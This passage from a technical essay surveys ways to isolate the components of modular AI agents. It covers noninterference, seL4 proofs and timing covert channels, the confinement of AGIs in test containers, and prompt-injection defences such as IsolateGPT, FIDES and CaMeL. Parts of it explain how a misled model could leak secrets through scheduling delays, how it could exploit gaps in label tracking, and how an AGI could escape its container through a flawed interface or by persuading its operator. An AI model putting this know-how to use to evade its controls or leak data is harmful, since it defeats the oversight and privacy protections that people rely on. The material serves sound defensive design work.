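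The learned scheduler is also the hardest part to verify, because its input includes free text of any kind and testers cannot list all the situations in which it might grant too much access. They can test the virology module more easily, by switching it off and measuring what knowledge the assistant loses. The scheduler's mistakes also matter more, because they can remove the restrictions on every part, whereas a mistake in the code module may spoil a script.

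Hearsay-II's scheduler lay between these options. Its program was fixed, but the knowledge sources supplied the ratings it used. Experience with Hearsay-II's lower levels suggests that judgment improves scheduling only when it is based on reliable information.

### A planner that proposes and a program that grants

A compromise is to separate judgment from authority. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) describes this division in general terms, with models generating outputs in a probabilistic plane and a deterministic plane scheduling and controlling them. The paper is a survey and proposal without experiments, so it supports the idea as a design but doesn't show how well it works.

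In the research assistant, the learned planner would fill in a request of fixed form that names a part, the data it should receive, the time it needs and any outside address. A small fixed program would then compare the request with the rules and grant all of it, some of it or none. Let *R* be the set of abilities and permissions requested, *U* the set this user may have, and *D* the set that is acceptable given the data already in use. The program grants what appears in all three sets:

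$$G = R \cap U \cap D$$

Suppose the planner requests the code module, the virology module and web access for the uncleared user. She is not cleared for the virology module. If the language core has already read her private notes, the rules for *D* also block web access, leaving only the code module. A planted sentence cannot add anything to *U* or *D*, even if it changes what the planner requests.

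The scheduler can be a program small enough to test completely. If a request can include any combination of six permissions, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible requests. Adding three yes-or-no facts (whether the user has clearance, whether the assistant has read private notes, and whether it has read outside text) gives 64 × 8 = 512 cases, and a tester can check every one. IsolateGPT, which confines apps built on language models, also places a central hub between them.

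The fixed program can check whether a request is allowed, but not whether it is sensible. A misled planner can still misuse its permissions while staying within the limits, for example by deleting a file that it may legitimately edit or by using the whole time allowance for useless work. It can also cause harm by omitting a step, such as sending a script to the checking program. A rule that only approves requested steps won't detect this omission, so the fixed program must itself require the check before it lets the tool runner execute anything.

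The program also needs a source for the facts it relies on. A user's clearance is an entry in a database, but a person or another system must judge whether a web page contains detailed virology. If a learned classifier makes that judgment, the fixed program is only as dependable as the classifier, and the 512 tests don't cover the classifier's errors.

The limits also bring back part of the original problem, because a ten-minute limit blocks the two-hour simulation even if the planner has good reasons to run it. The company could raise the limit for everyone, which would also let a misled planner run longer jobs, or pass unusual requests to a person. Human approval preserves flexibility but takes time, and a person who receives too many requests may approve them without much thought. Lin and colleagues cite reports from engineers who use AI in about 60 percent of their work but can fully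 delegate at most 20 percent of their tasks, so frequent human involvement is still normal.

Even when decisions about access are correct, the time at which one part runs can carry information to another, although neither has permission to send the other a message.

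## What isolation between parts means

The company can deny the research assistant's tool runner access to the user's notes, but the time the language core takes to read them may still reveal something about them to the tool runner. Whether this counts as a failure of isolation depends on which property the company wants. Fault isolation means that a crash in one part doesn't stop the others. If a malformed web page crashes the tool runner, the memory store keeps running. Access restriction means that a part cannot reach a particular resource, such as a file, a network address or another part's memory. Noninterference means that a part's secrets do not affect anything the other parts can observe.

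A system can have one of these properties without the others. Programs that the same user starts on a personal computer have separate memory, so one can crash without crashing the others, but they can usually open the same files. The tool runner that can't open the notes but can time the language core is an example of access restriction without noninterference. Noninterference also doesn't guarantee fault isolation. If a bad web page crashes every part at once, the assistant stops working even though nobody learns anything about the notes.

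Being able to load and unload a part provides none of the three. In *Composable OS Kernel Architectures for Autonomous Intelligence*, Singh and Kothari (2025) propose running neural networks as loadable modules inside the Linux kernel to avoid the delay of switching between the kernel and ordinary programs. An operator can add or remove such a module without restarting the computer, but a loaded module has full system privileges, so it can access any file and a fault in it can crash the machine. Singh and Kothari acknowledge these risks and would keep only the most time-critical functions in the kernel.

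Access restriction also depends on where the check runs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular agents that work with their users' files and accounts. In all four, the code that controls file access had the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the text-processing code may be able to bypass the check.

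### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service that somebody else wrote. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from passing the data on to the service's owner. Restricting access can't help, because the service needs the data to do its job. A leak is also harder to notice than a wrong answer, because it usually leaves the customer no evidence.

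Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels use anything that the service can change and its owner can later read. The service may write the data to a file, or simply remember them until its owner calls.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as its bill. A service could encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount it charges.
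- Covert channels were never meant to carry information. The service might alternate between heavy and light use of the disk, for example, while another program measures how much the computer slows down.

A storage channel can exist even if the service is only allowed to read files. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, so a program can find out whether a file is open. The service can send a 1 by opening a file and a 0 by leaving it closed. With two more files to signal "sent" and "received", it can transmit a stream of bits to its owner's program.

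Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop most of these leaks, but the program would be nearly useless because it couldn't even call the operating system to read a file. Lampson's more practical rule allows a confined program to call programs that the customer trusts, and requires every other program it calls to be confined too. The research assistant's scheduler applies this rule by blocking web access once the language core has read the notes. A confined program must also keep nothing from one call to the next, which is another reason to empty the language core's context and cache between users.

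Lampson proposed blocking the legitimate and covert channels by letting the customer fix in advance what goes into them. The customer would work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system would make the service's use of the machine match a set pattern by slowing the service down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. He recognized that this could be inefficient and suggested limiting the capacity of a covert channel as a less wasteful alternative. Steven Lipner was more pessimistic in 1975. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, he found that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

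### Noninterference as an equation

Lampson's approach requires a designer to list every channel, and he doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for even a moderately complex system. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, instead defined security by the output users receive, so the definition covers channels nobody has thought of. Let *w* be a sequence of commands that users give to a system, and let *p*_G(*w*) be the same sequence with all commands from group *G* deleted. Group *G* does not interfere with user *u* if, for every *w*, *u* receives the same output after *w* as after *p*_G(*w*).

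For parts that handle secrets, a closely related form is more convenient. It compares two runs that differ only in one part's secret input. Let *s* and *s*′ be two possible secrets of part *A*, let *x* be all the other inputs to the system, and let *O*_B be everything that part *B* can observe. Part *A*'s secret does not interfere with *B* if

$$O_B(x, s) = O_B(x, s') \quad \text{for all } x, s, s'$$

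In the research assistant, *A* could be the private memory store, *s* the user's notes and *B* the code module. As a weight-level module, the code module shares the language core's hidden states, so it fails this test whenever it is switched on while the notes are in the core's context.

Running the code module as a separate program with its own copy of the base model makes noninterference possible but doesn't ensure it. If the language core reads the notes and then writes the code module's instructions, a phrase such as "use the same method as in the school study" passes on part of the notes. To satisfy the equation, the core could write the instructions before it reads the notes, or a part that never receives the notes could write the instructions.

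The equation needs a change for language models, which usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they compute. Two runs with the same notes may then give different outputs although nothing has leaked. The two secrets must instead give every possible observation *o* the same probability:

$$\Pr[O_B = o \mid x, s] = \Pr[O_B = o \mid x, s'] \quad \text{for all } o, x, s, s'$$

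Suppose the language core tells the code module which of two statistical packages to use, and picks each half the time. If some notes shift the odds to 60 and 40 percent, the module can detect the difference over many requests. The observation *o* has to cover the whole series of choices. If it covered only single choices, the core could pick the same package twice in a row for one set of notes and choose independently for another. Each choice on its own would still be 50-50, but the pair would reveal something about the notes.

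Nobody can check such a condition by trying every run. Fifty possible commands form almost 10¹⁷ sequences of ten. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives conditions on single steps that together guarantee the original, non-random property for sequences of any length:

1. If two states of the system look the same to part *B*, then *B*'s actions give the same output in both.
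2. If two states look the same to *B* and the same action happens in both, the resulting states also look the same to *B*.
3. An action by a part that must not influence *B* leaves *B*'s view of the system unchanged.

If two runs start in the same state and differ only in that one omits the forbidden part's actions, the second condition keeps *B*'s views equal at each shared action, and the third keeps them equal at each omitted action. The first condition then ensures that *B* receives the same outputs in both runs. Proving noninterference for an operating system therefore requires examining each kind of operation, which is laborious but possible.

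### Address spaces, capabilities and separation kernels

An operating system keeps processes apart mainly by giving them separate address spaces. When a program uses a memory address, the processor looks it up in that program's table, which only the kernel can change. If the tool runner's table has no entry that leads to the memory store's data, the tool runner can't address that data and so can't read it.

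Some systems also require an explicit grant for every other resource. This grant is called a capability (unrelated to a capability profile). It is a token, stored in the kernel, that refers to one object and lists what the program holding it may do with that object. A program without a capability for the network cannot send anything over it, even if the program's code has been altered. On an ordinary system, a program typically inherits all the permissions of the user who started it.

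In 1981 John Rushby described a separation kernel, which mainly keeps processes apart and lets them communicate only through specified channels. The system should resemble separate computers joined by a few known cables. The kernel does so little that verifying it may be feasible. Rushby initially proposed removing the permitted channels from the design and proving that the remaining parts were completely isolated. He later reported that other researchers had found a subtle flaw in this approach, although the technique for proving complete isolation needed only minor corrections.

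### What the seL4 proofs cover

The most thorough work of this kind concerns seL4, a microkernel, meaning a kernel that leaves most services to ordinary programs. *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) presents a computer-checked proof that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code can enforce a policy on information flow between groups of programs, called partitions. The proof assumes that all code running after the system has started may be malicious, may cooperate and may know everything about the system except the other partitions' contents. This assumption suits AI modules, whose behavior nobody can predict in detail.

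The proof builds on an earlier proof that the C code meets its specification, which took about 25 person-years. Adding information flow took another 51 person-months, including about 26 for the proof itself and 23 for making the specification more precise. If a specification allows the kernel to return either 0 or 1, an implementation could comply and still return a secret bit, so the researchers had to remove every such choice that a program could observe.

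They also found information leaks that surprised even people who had worked with seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears, so a program that gives up its own capability may be able to tell whether another partition still holds one. To prevent this, they kept a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary in a place no program can reach. Messages that make the sender wait for the receiver also leak information, because the receiver can signal back by making the sender wait. Between partitions, the policy therefore relies on notifications that don't make the sender wait and on memory that one side can only read.

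These restrictions make the links between partitions static. An operator sets up the links at the start, and no program can later remove them. But the research assistant's scheduler grants and withdraws access with each request. To keep the system covered by the proof, the company could prepare a fixed layout for each capability profile and restart the system when the profile changes. Inside a partition, programs may still start other programs, allocate memory and pass on capabilities.

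seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people must still check by other means. The hardware must work as the model predicts, and about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of startup code must be correct. On some processors, an automatic check of the compiled program has removed the need to trust the compiler. The proofs also assume that no device misuses direct memory access, which lets it read and write memory without going through the processor. Graphics processors normally use this kind of access, so a language core running on one would need separately verified drivers before the proofs could apply to it.

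The information-flow proof models the machine's memory and registers but not how long each operation takes, so it does not cover timing. It does show that the order in which partitions run reveals nothing, because the scheduler gives them fixed-length turns in a fixed order. But in the version that Murray and colleagues verified, a partition could run slightly past its turn by calling the kernel just before the turn ended, and the next partition could detect the delay.

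### Sending bits with a clock

Suppose a scheduler divides time into slots of 10 milliseconds. The language core runs first in each slot, and the tool runner starts as soon as the core has finished. The core can finish early to send a 0 and late to send a 1, and the tool runner reads the bit by checking a clock when it starts. With 100 slots a second, this gives up to

$$\frac{1 \text{ bit}}{0.01 \text{ s}} = 100 \text{ bits per second}$$

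A 3,000-character page of notes, at 8 bits per character, would take four minutes to send. If the tool runner could tell four finishing times apart, the rate would double. Even a well-behaved core reveals something about the length of the notes, because longer notes take longer to read.

Making the finishing times less regular slows the channel but does not close it. If random delays cause the tool runner to misread a fraction *p* of the bits, information theory puts the usable part of each bit at

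$$1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

For *p* = 0.11, this is about half a bit, so the core can still send 50 bits a second with a suitable error-correcting code. Lampson noted in 1973 that even a tiny effect on the system's performance is enough for reliable, if slow, communication. Random delays can also cause problems in machines that must react on time. *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) warns that adding noise to a schedule raises the risk of missed deadlines.

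Fixed slots close this path because the core keeps the processor for the full 10 milliseconds whether it needs them or not, so the tool runner always starts at the same moment. If the core needs only 4 milliseconds, the other 6, or 60 percent of the slot, are wasted unless the scheduler uses them for other work within the same partition. Giving them to another part would reopen the path. The scheduler could instead shorten the slots to 4 milliseconds, but a 10-millisecond job would then need three of them.

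A compromise is to let the core pick one of four slot lengths once a minute. Its choices can leak at most 2 bits a minute, so leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take over two hours, and leaking the page of notes would take more than eight days. Whether that is slow enough depends on the secret and on how long the core keeps it.

### Clearing the processor's traces

A program leaves traces inside the processor even when it runs in a fixed slot. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If the language core fills the cache with its own data, the tool runner's next memory accesses take longer, and the tool runner can measure the difference. A program also leaves similar traces in the components that predict its next instructions.

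*Time Protection* (2018) proposed that the operating system should prevent such leaks just as it protects memory. The system can reset a component at every switch if parts take turns using it, but has to divide the component between parts that use it at the same time. For instance, it can divide a shared cache by giving each part only memory pages that map to its own section of the cache. In tests, the method closed all the timing channels that the researchers studied and slowed programs only slightly, although Intel-type processors lacked some of the reset operations needed for complete protection.

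The reset itself can leak information, because clearing a cache takes longer if it holds changed data that the processor must first write to main memory. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) therefore requires the system to wait after every reset until the longest time a reset could take has passed. Parts that don't trust each other must never share a processor core through hyperthreading, which runs two programs on the core at once. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) notes that no mainstream hardware can divide a core's internal resources between the two programs.

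Software cannot close every timing channel on hardware that offers no complete reset. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) found timing channels even after every kind of reset that the tested processors supported. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), Wistoff, Schneider and their colleagues added an instruction to an open-source processor that clears all the hidden state in the core and takes the same time whatever ran before. Programs ran only about 2 percent slower, so Lipner's pessimism about performance doesn't hold for this kind of channel, at least on a simple processor. Idle slots still waste processor time.

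Formal proofs are beginning to cover timing. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor design reveals through timing only what a written contract permits, such as which memory addresses a program uses. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, a talk at the 2026 seL4 Summit, Sison (2026) described the verification of time protection for seL4 as still under way. The talk also presented new mechanisms for one-way communication, intended to prevent any timing signal from reaching the sender. All this work concerns central processors, whereas large language models mostly run on graphics processors.

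### Requirements for an AGI container

A system whose parts are well isolated from each other can still need confining as a whole. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets out requirements for a container in which researchers can safely test an AGI whose abilities and goals they don't know. The requirements are for an AGI as a whole, but some also apply between the parts of a modular one.

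| Requirement | Where it applies in a modular system |
|---|---|
| Prevent unintended inputs and outputs | Between parts, and between the system and the outside world |
| Protect logs and debugging information | Whole system: no part may alter the record of what it did |
| Allow reliable checks that can shut the system down | Each part, and the system as a whole |
| Give the same result when rerun on the same inputs | Whole system: one unpredictable part is enough to spoil it |
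| Restore the hardware to a clean state after a test | Whole system, including the software built into its devices |
| Keep simultaneous tests from communicating | Between tests, and between parts tested side by side |

Repeatable runs also make noninterference easier to test. If all randomness comes from a recorded starting number, a tester can rerun the assistant with the same number but different notes. Any change in what the code module receives is then a leak.

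Babcock and colleagues also describe an attack from inside. Suppose an AGI consists of two components that send each other input, and one of them mishandles messages that are too long. The AGI could produce a message that makes that component run new code, allowing the AGI to escape the limits of its own program. Dividing a system into parts adds interfaces where this can happen, and each interface needs a check on what passes through it. Separate address spaces would confine the damage to the component that failed.

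Isolating the parts does not stop an AGI from persuading its operator to let it out. One proposed defense restricts the AGI to answering a few multiple-choice questions, but Babcock and colleagues class this as "heavy" containment, which severely limits a system's usefulness. They call a measure "medium" if it noticeably reduces performance, which fits the half-empty slots. In 2016 they found no available software that met all their requirements, and they recommended several overlapping layers of protection because sandboxes and virtual machines still had exploitable faults.

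### Known and limited flow

A language core that exchanged nothing with the other parts would satisfy noninterference but could not summarize a paper. Useful parts have to communicate, so the realistic goal is to let information flow only along known paths and in limited amounts.

Rushby's example of a known path is an encryption device. Confidential messages enter on its "red" side and leave on its "black" side for a public network. The text must pass through the encryption unit, but the address must remain readable, so the address takes a bypass. The red side therefore interferes with the black side, which violates ordinary noninterference. Rushby instead used Haigh and Young's version, in which a red action may affect the black side only if the encryption unit or the bypass acts in between. Murray and colleagues proved a variant of this property for seL4.

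Such a proof establishes which path the information takes but not what passes along it. A malicious program on the red side could hide part of a message in the address field. Rushby treats the correct behavior of the bypass as a separate problem. The research assistant has the same problem with the language core's progress reports to the planner. If the core has read the private notes, a free-text report of 500 characters could carry up to 4,000 bits of them. If the core must choose from eight fixed messages and send them at fixed times, each report carries at most 3 bits, and twenty reports carry at most 60. But the core then can't report why a script failed unless somebody foresaw the reason and wrote a message for it.

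## Isolating parts built from language models

Restricting the language core to a short list of fixed messages can limit the information that reaches the planner, but not the information that reaches the code module, which works on the same hidden states as the core.

### Modules inside one network

Suppose a cleared user has both the code and virology modules switched on, and the assistant analyses a file of confidential patient records that only the code module should process. With GRAM's layer sum, and leaving out attention, the hidden state of one token changes over two layers as follows:

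$$h_1 = h_0 + G_1(h_0) + C_1(h_0) + V_1(h_0)$$

$$h_2 = h_1 + G_2(h_1) + C_2(h_1) + V_2(h_1)$$

Here *G* is the general block, *C* the code block and *V* the virology block of each layer. If the token comes from the file, *V*₁ processes the records directly, because its input is *h*₀. The input of *V*₂ is *h*₁, which also contains *C*₁(*h*₀), the code module's results. If *C*₁ adds 1 to some position of the hidden state whenever a record mentions an infection, *V*₂ receives that 1. The arrangement therefore fails noninterference, the condition that one part's secrets change nothing another part can observe.

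Subtracting *C*₁(*h*₀) before *V*₂ runs would not be enough, because the general block has also computed results from the records, and after a few layers the contributions are too mixed for subtraction to separate. Switching the virology module off for the file's tokens and on for all others would also fail, because attention carries information from the file's tokens to later ones. If the company also blocked attention between the two groups of tokens, the virology module would be safely confined, but only because it would in effect be running on a separate text without the file.

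The company also can't filter what a module contributes, because the module's switch acts on its whole output. The switch can't let through a fact about viruses while holding back a patient's name, because neither has a known location in the hidden state.

An operator can leave out a weight-level module but can't sandbox it once it is loaded. Under any access rule, the language core and its loaded modules count as one part, so a file may enter the core's context only if every loaded module is allowed to access it.

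### Instructions and data in one context

Running the parts as separate programs lets the operating system control which of them can communicate, but not what a message does when it arrives. A well-written conventional program keeps its instructions apart from its data, so it rejects a command typed into a price field as an invalid number. A language model receives instructions and data as tokens in the same context, and nothing inside the model reliably keeps them apart. A message sent by a permitted path can therefore change what the receiving model does, and if the receiver has more permissions than the sender, the sender can in effect use them.

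In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues compared agents with operating systems, treating the context as the agent's working memory and the language model as an untrusted user. All four agents they studied put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, as if every program on a computer could write to the same memory. The four were chosen to represent different approaches and include IronClaw, which makes security a main goal, and NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a protected environment, so the fault isn't limited to designs that neglect security.

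The agents also keep some of their security rules in text files that the model reads along with the rest of its context. Later text in the context can override these rules, but it can't override a file permission. Several of the agents' protections failed in tests even against attackers with modest abilities. An operator should therefore test the isolation between parts rather than rely on the design documents.

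### IsolateGPT's hub and spokes

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) applied process isolation to assistants that run third-party apps. Each app runs in its own process, called a spoke, with its own language model and memory. A central process, the hub, receives the user's request, picks the app and passes on the data it needs. The hub uses a model for planning, but conventional programs called operators send and receive the messages in both the hub and the spokes. Operators follow a fixed procedure, so the text they carry can't change what they do.

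Suppose an email app needs a file from a cloud-storage app. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The email app's operator asks the hub for a function, such as retrieving a file. It doesn't name an app.
2. The hub returns the form that the request and the reply must have.
3. The email app's operator sends a request in that form, and the hub relays it to the storage app.
4. The storage app's operator checks the form, and its model carries out the request.
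5. The reply returns through the hub, and the email app's operator checks its form too.

The operators discard any message with the wrong form. The user must approve the initial request for a function, the formatted request and the reply, but can also grant lasting permission. Each app has only a temporary identifier, which makes it harder for one app to find out which others the user has installed.

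A form check works well for a date, a whole number or a web address, but it can't establish that a free-text field is harmless, so the user has to inspect messages that contain one. To help, the hub compares each request with the plan it made before any app ran and displays a warning if the request wasn't part of the plan.

Separate contexts also prevent accidents. In one test, a user gave her medical history to a health app and later asked a travel app to book a flight. The version without isolation passed the history to the travel app because both apps had requested "personal" data. IsolateGPT also prepared to share it but needed her permission first. In another test, a fiction-writing app instructed the model to be imaginative and a diagnosis app instructed it to be objective. With both instructions in one context, the version without isolation answered a question about fatigue with a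 mixture of story and diagnosis, while IsolateGPT ran only the diagnosis app.

Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks. About 20 percent succeeded against the version without isolation. With IsolateGPT, 7.6 percent reached a prompt asking the user for permission, and the system displayed a warning every time. The final protection is therefore the user's decision, and the experiment didn't measure how users decide.

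On tasks that used apps, IsolateGPT answered as accurately as the version without isolation. Isolation added less than 30 percent to the response time for 75.73 percent of the queries. This figure depends heavily on the mix of queries, because 62 of the 103 used one app or none. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Type of query | Queries | Without isolation | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
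| No app | 42 | 19.5 | 21.4 |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 | 65.3 |
| Several apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 | 49.3 |

Isolation roughly doubled the time for queries that used several apps, the case closest to a modular AGI. Most of the extra time went into planning, since every spoke makes its own plan. The test program granted all permissions automatically, so the times don't include the user reading and clicking through permission requests. In a sample of a tenth of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

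Wu and colleagues designed IsolateGPT to keep damage in one app from spreading to other apps without permission. They don't try to protect an app from harmful content that it reads itself, so a malicious email can still mislead the email app.

### Labels in FIDES

IsolateGPT controls which apps may exchange messages, but it doesn't record where a message's content came from. Information flow control tracks this by labeling data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and it blocks flows that break the rules. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES on this principle.

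In one version of their scheme, a label consists of the set *R* of people who may read the data and a mark *t*, which is either "trusted" or "untrusted". When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result may go only to people who were allowed to read both, and it is trusted only if both pieces were:

$$(R_1, t_1) \sqcup (R_2, t_2) = (R_1 \cap R_2,\; t_1 \sqcup t_2)$$

In the research assistant, anyone may read the influenza paper, but it is untrusted because it came from the web. Only the user and her supervisor may read her notes, which are trusted. Once the paper and the notes are both in the language core's context, the context is labeled "user and supervisor, untrusted". Everything the core writes from then on gets the same label, since nobody can tell which words in the context influenced the output.

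Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules, which a conventional program checks before every tool call:

- The agent may take an action with consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if trusted data alone led to it.
- The agent may send information only to recipients who are all in its set of permitted readers.

The second rule stops the core from sending the summary to a journalist. The first rule also stops it from sending the summary to the supervisor, even if the user asked for that, because the core chose the action after reading an untrusted page. An agent that puts everything it reads into one context therefore loses most of its useful abilities as soon as it reads a web page.

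FIDES avoids this by keeping restricted data out of the main model's context. If a tool's result has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores the result in a variable and puts only the variable's name in the context. A second, quarantined model without tools can process the contents. For the summary, the main model calls the tool that fetches the paper, has the quarantined model summarize the variable's contents, and calls the mail tool to send the supervisor the variable that holds the summary. The policy can allow this last call because the main model chose the action and the recipient without reading the paper, so only the body of the message is untrusted.

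Some plans depend on what the page contains. For example, if the assistant should rerun the analysis only when the paper comes with its data, the main model needs to find out whether it does. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no" and record this restriction in the label. A policy may then accept the untrusted answer because it carries only one bit.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o-based agents completed when not under attack. The simple agent puts all results into its context.

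| Environment | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent, with checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the simple agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted 20 successes against the simple agent and 3 against FIDES, but the researchers inspected these by hand and attributed them to scoring errors or to actions that the policy allowed.

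The checks provide the security, and hiding data in variables recovers some of the usefulness they remove. Averaged over the four environments, the simple agent completed 84 percent of tasks without the checks and 42 percent with them, while FIDES completed 50 percent with them. The more capable model o1 narrowed the gap with the unprotected agent, raising FIDES from 41 to 68 percent in the travel tasks, because it handled the variables better. Some failures are intended, since several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the first rule forbids when the file is untrusted.

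FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It covers data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the assistant contacts a statistics server only when the notes mention a failed experiment, the contact alone reveals something about the notes. Costa and colleagues judged that blocking such inferences would be too restrictive, since the agent could hardly take any publicly visible action after reading a secret. The labels also don't make the content accurate, so an untrusted page can still cause the quarantined model to write a false summary, which FIDES would deliver to the permitted reader.

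### Plans written as programs in CaMeL

CaMeL (2025) also separates a privileged model from a quarantined one, but the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program before the system reads any untrusted data. For the influenza paper, the program might fetch the page, pass it to the quarantined model for a summary and send the result to the user. The privileged model never reads the page, so the page can't change the program.

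In CaMeL, every value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that each tool has its own rules about these records. A payment tool can require that the account number come from a trusted source, which is more precise than a general rule about trusted contexts. But the protection depends on people writing every tool's rules correctly.

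*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains how these checks supplement a sandbox. A sandbox can allow or forbid a program to send email, but unlike CaMeL, it doesn't check whether a message's text came from private notes.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Using GPT-5.2 as its model, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with the policy checks off and 18 of 48 with them on. Using MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 and 18. Girrens and Wang found a similar loss with their own system, SPA, which, like CaMeL, fixes the whole plan in advance. Checking labels reduced SPA's score on AgentDojo from 53.0 to 29.0 percent, mainly because many legitimate tasks require an action to depend on outside data.

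Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's tracking has gaps of a kind computer scientists have known about for decades. CaMeL raises a variable's label only if the program actually changes the variable. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the user's notes mention a diagnosis. If they don't, the program leaves the variable unchanged, so it stays public even though its value now reveals that the notes mention no diagnosis.

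The other gap is in the code around the tracked program. If an attempt fails, CaMeL tries again using a loop written in ordinary Python, without labels. Whether the policy stopped an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of information about it. One bit may be harmless, but a loop can repeat the attempt and release a new bit each time. CaMeL's labels can't prevent this because they don't cover the surrounding code. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that features of Python, such as exceptions that redirect a program, make information flows hard to analyse, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

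### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Garby and colleagues introduced such a language, the LLMbda calculus, in February 2026. A program in it can send text to a language model, run the code that the model returns, make a temporary copy of the conversation and clear it. The conversation and all values have labels. If a program takes a branch because of a secret and tries to add to a public conversation while in that branch, the interpreter stops it. This closes the gap with the skipped change, because the program can't make the change in the other case either.

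The main theorem is a form of noninterference for programs that use probabilities and may never finish. Let *μ* and *ν* be the probabilities of each visible result under two different secrets. Their sums may be less than 1, and the missing probability is the chance that the program doesn't finish. The theorem states that some third distribution *ω* is at least as large as both:

$$\mu \le \omega, \quad \nu \le \omega, \quad \sum_o \omega(o) \le 1$$

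Suppose that with one set of notes, the visible result is "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.3, and the program never finishes with probability 0.2. With another set, these probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. This pair is consistent with the theorem, because an *ω* of 0.5 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no" is at least as large as each result's probability under either set of notes, and it adds up to 1. If the second set instead gave 0.2 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no", *ω* would have to be at least 0.5 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no". That adds up to 1.2, which is more than 1, so no program in the language can behave this way.

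The difference between the two distributions, measured as half the sum of the gaps between their entries, is therefore at most the average chance of not finishing. In the permitted example, the difference and the average chance are both 0.15. If a program always finishes, the two distributions must be identical, which is exact noninterference.

The theorem holds for every program in the language, including programs that a misled model writes while the agent is running. This is much stronger than a test result. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof, and the interpreter that the proof describes is the one that runs the agent. But the proof relies on several assumptions:

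- The labels are correct where data enters the system. If a tool marks a web page as trusted, the theorem protects nothing.
- The model's answers follow fixed probabilities that depend only on the conversation it receives. The code that contacts the model over the network is outside the proof.
- Observers see only results. The theorem tolerates what they can infer from a run that never ends, and the language has no notion of time, so timing is outside it too.

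Developers can also override a trust label with a command called "endorse". For instance, a program may treat an untrusted email's category as trusted after checking that it is one of a few fixed words. A second theorem shows that such overrides can't weaken the protection of secrets, but developers are still responsible for judging whether an override is wise.

The researchers wrote an agent called Randori to test the language on the banking tasks. Randori first tries out its program on simulated tools, so failed attempts leave no restrictive labels behind, then runs the finished program on the real tools. Using GPT-5.2 with checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, twice as many as CaMeL with checks on. Across three models, it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

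Randori's results are not fully comparable with CaMeL's, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets its model write "endorse" commands into the program, though only before the model has read outside data. When this option was removed for two of the models, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 for one and from 31 to 26 for the other. The margins of error are also wide because there were only 16 different tasks. For Randori's best result, the margin is about 19 percentage points either way.

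### Recovering when labels block the work

In all these systems, the label of a context can only become more restrictive. If *R*ᵢ is the set of people who may read the *i*-th piece of data in a context, then after *n* pieces the permitted readers of the whole are

$$R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_n$$

Each new source the language core reads can remove people from the set allowed to see its data but never add them back, and reading something reliable doesn't make an untrusted context trusted. Suppose the core has read the user's notes, which only she and her supervisor may read, and she then asks the assistant to send a statistical result to a co-author. The policy blocks the message, and trying again or reading more sources can't change that. Over a long job, restrictions accumulate until the core can do little except answer the user, and an AGI's jobs would be much longer than those in AgentDojo.

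In July 2026, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, proposed a way to recover. When APPA blocks a tool call, it searches a list of operations that the company has registered in advance and reports which of them would make the call permissible. It considers four routes:

1. The agent completes a missing earlier step, such as a check that the policy requires before a script runs.
2. An authority approves this exact call. The authority can be a fixed rule, a person or another model, and its approval doesn't extend to later calls or change any label.
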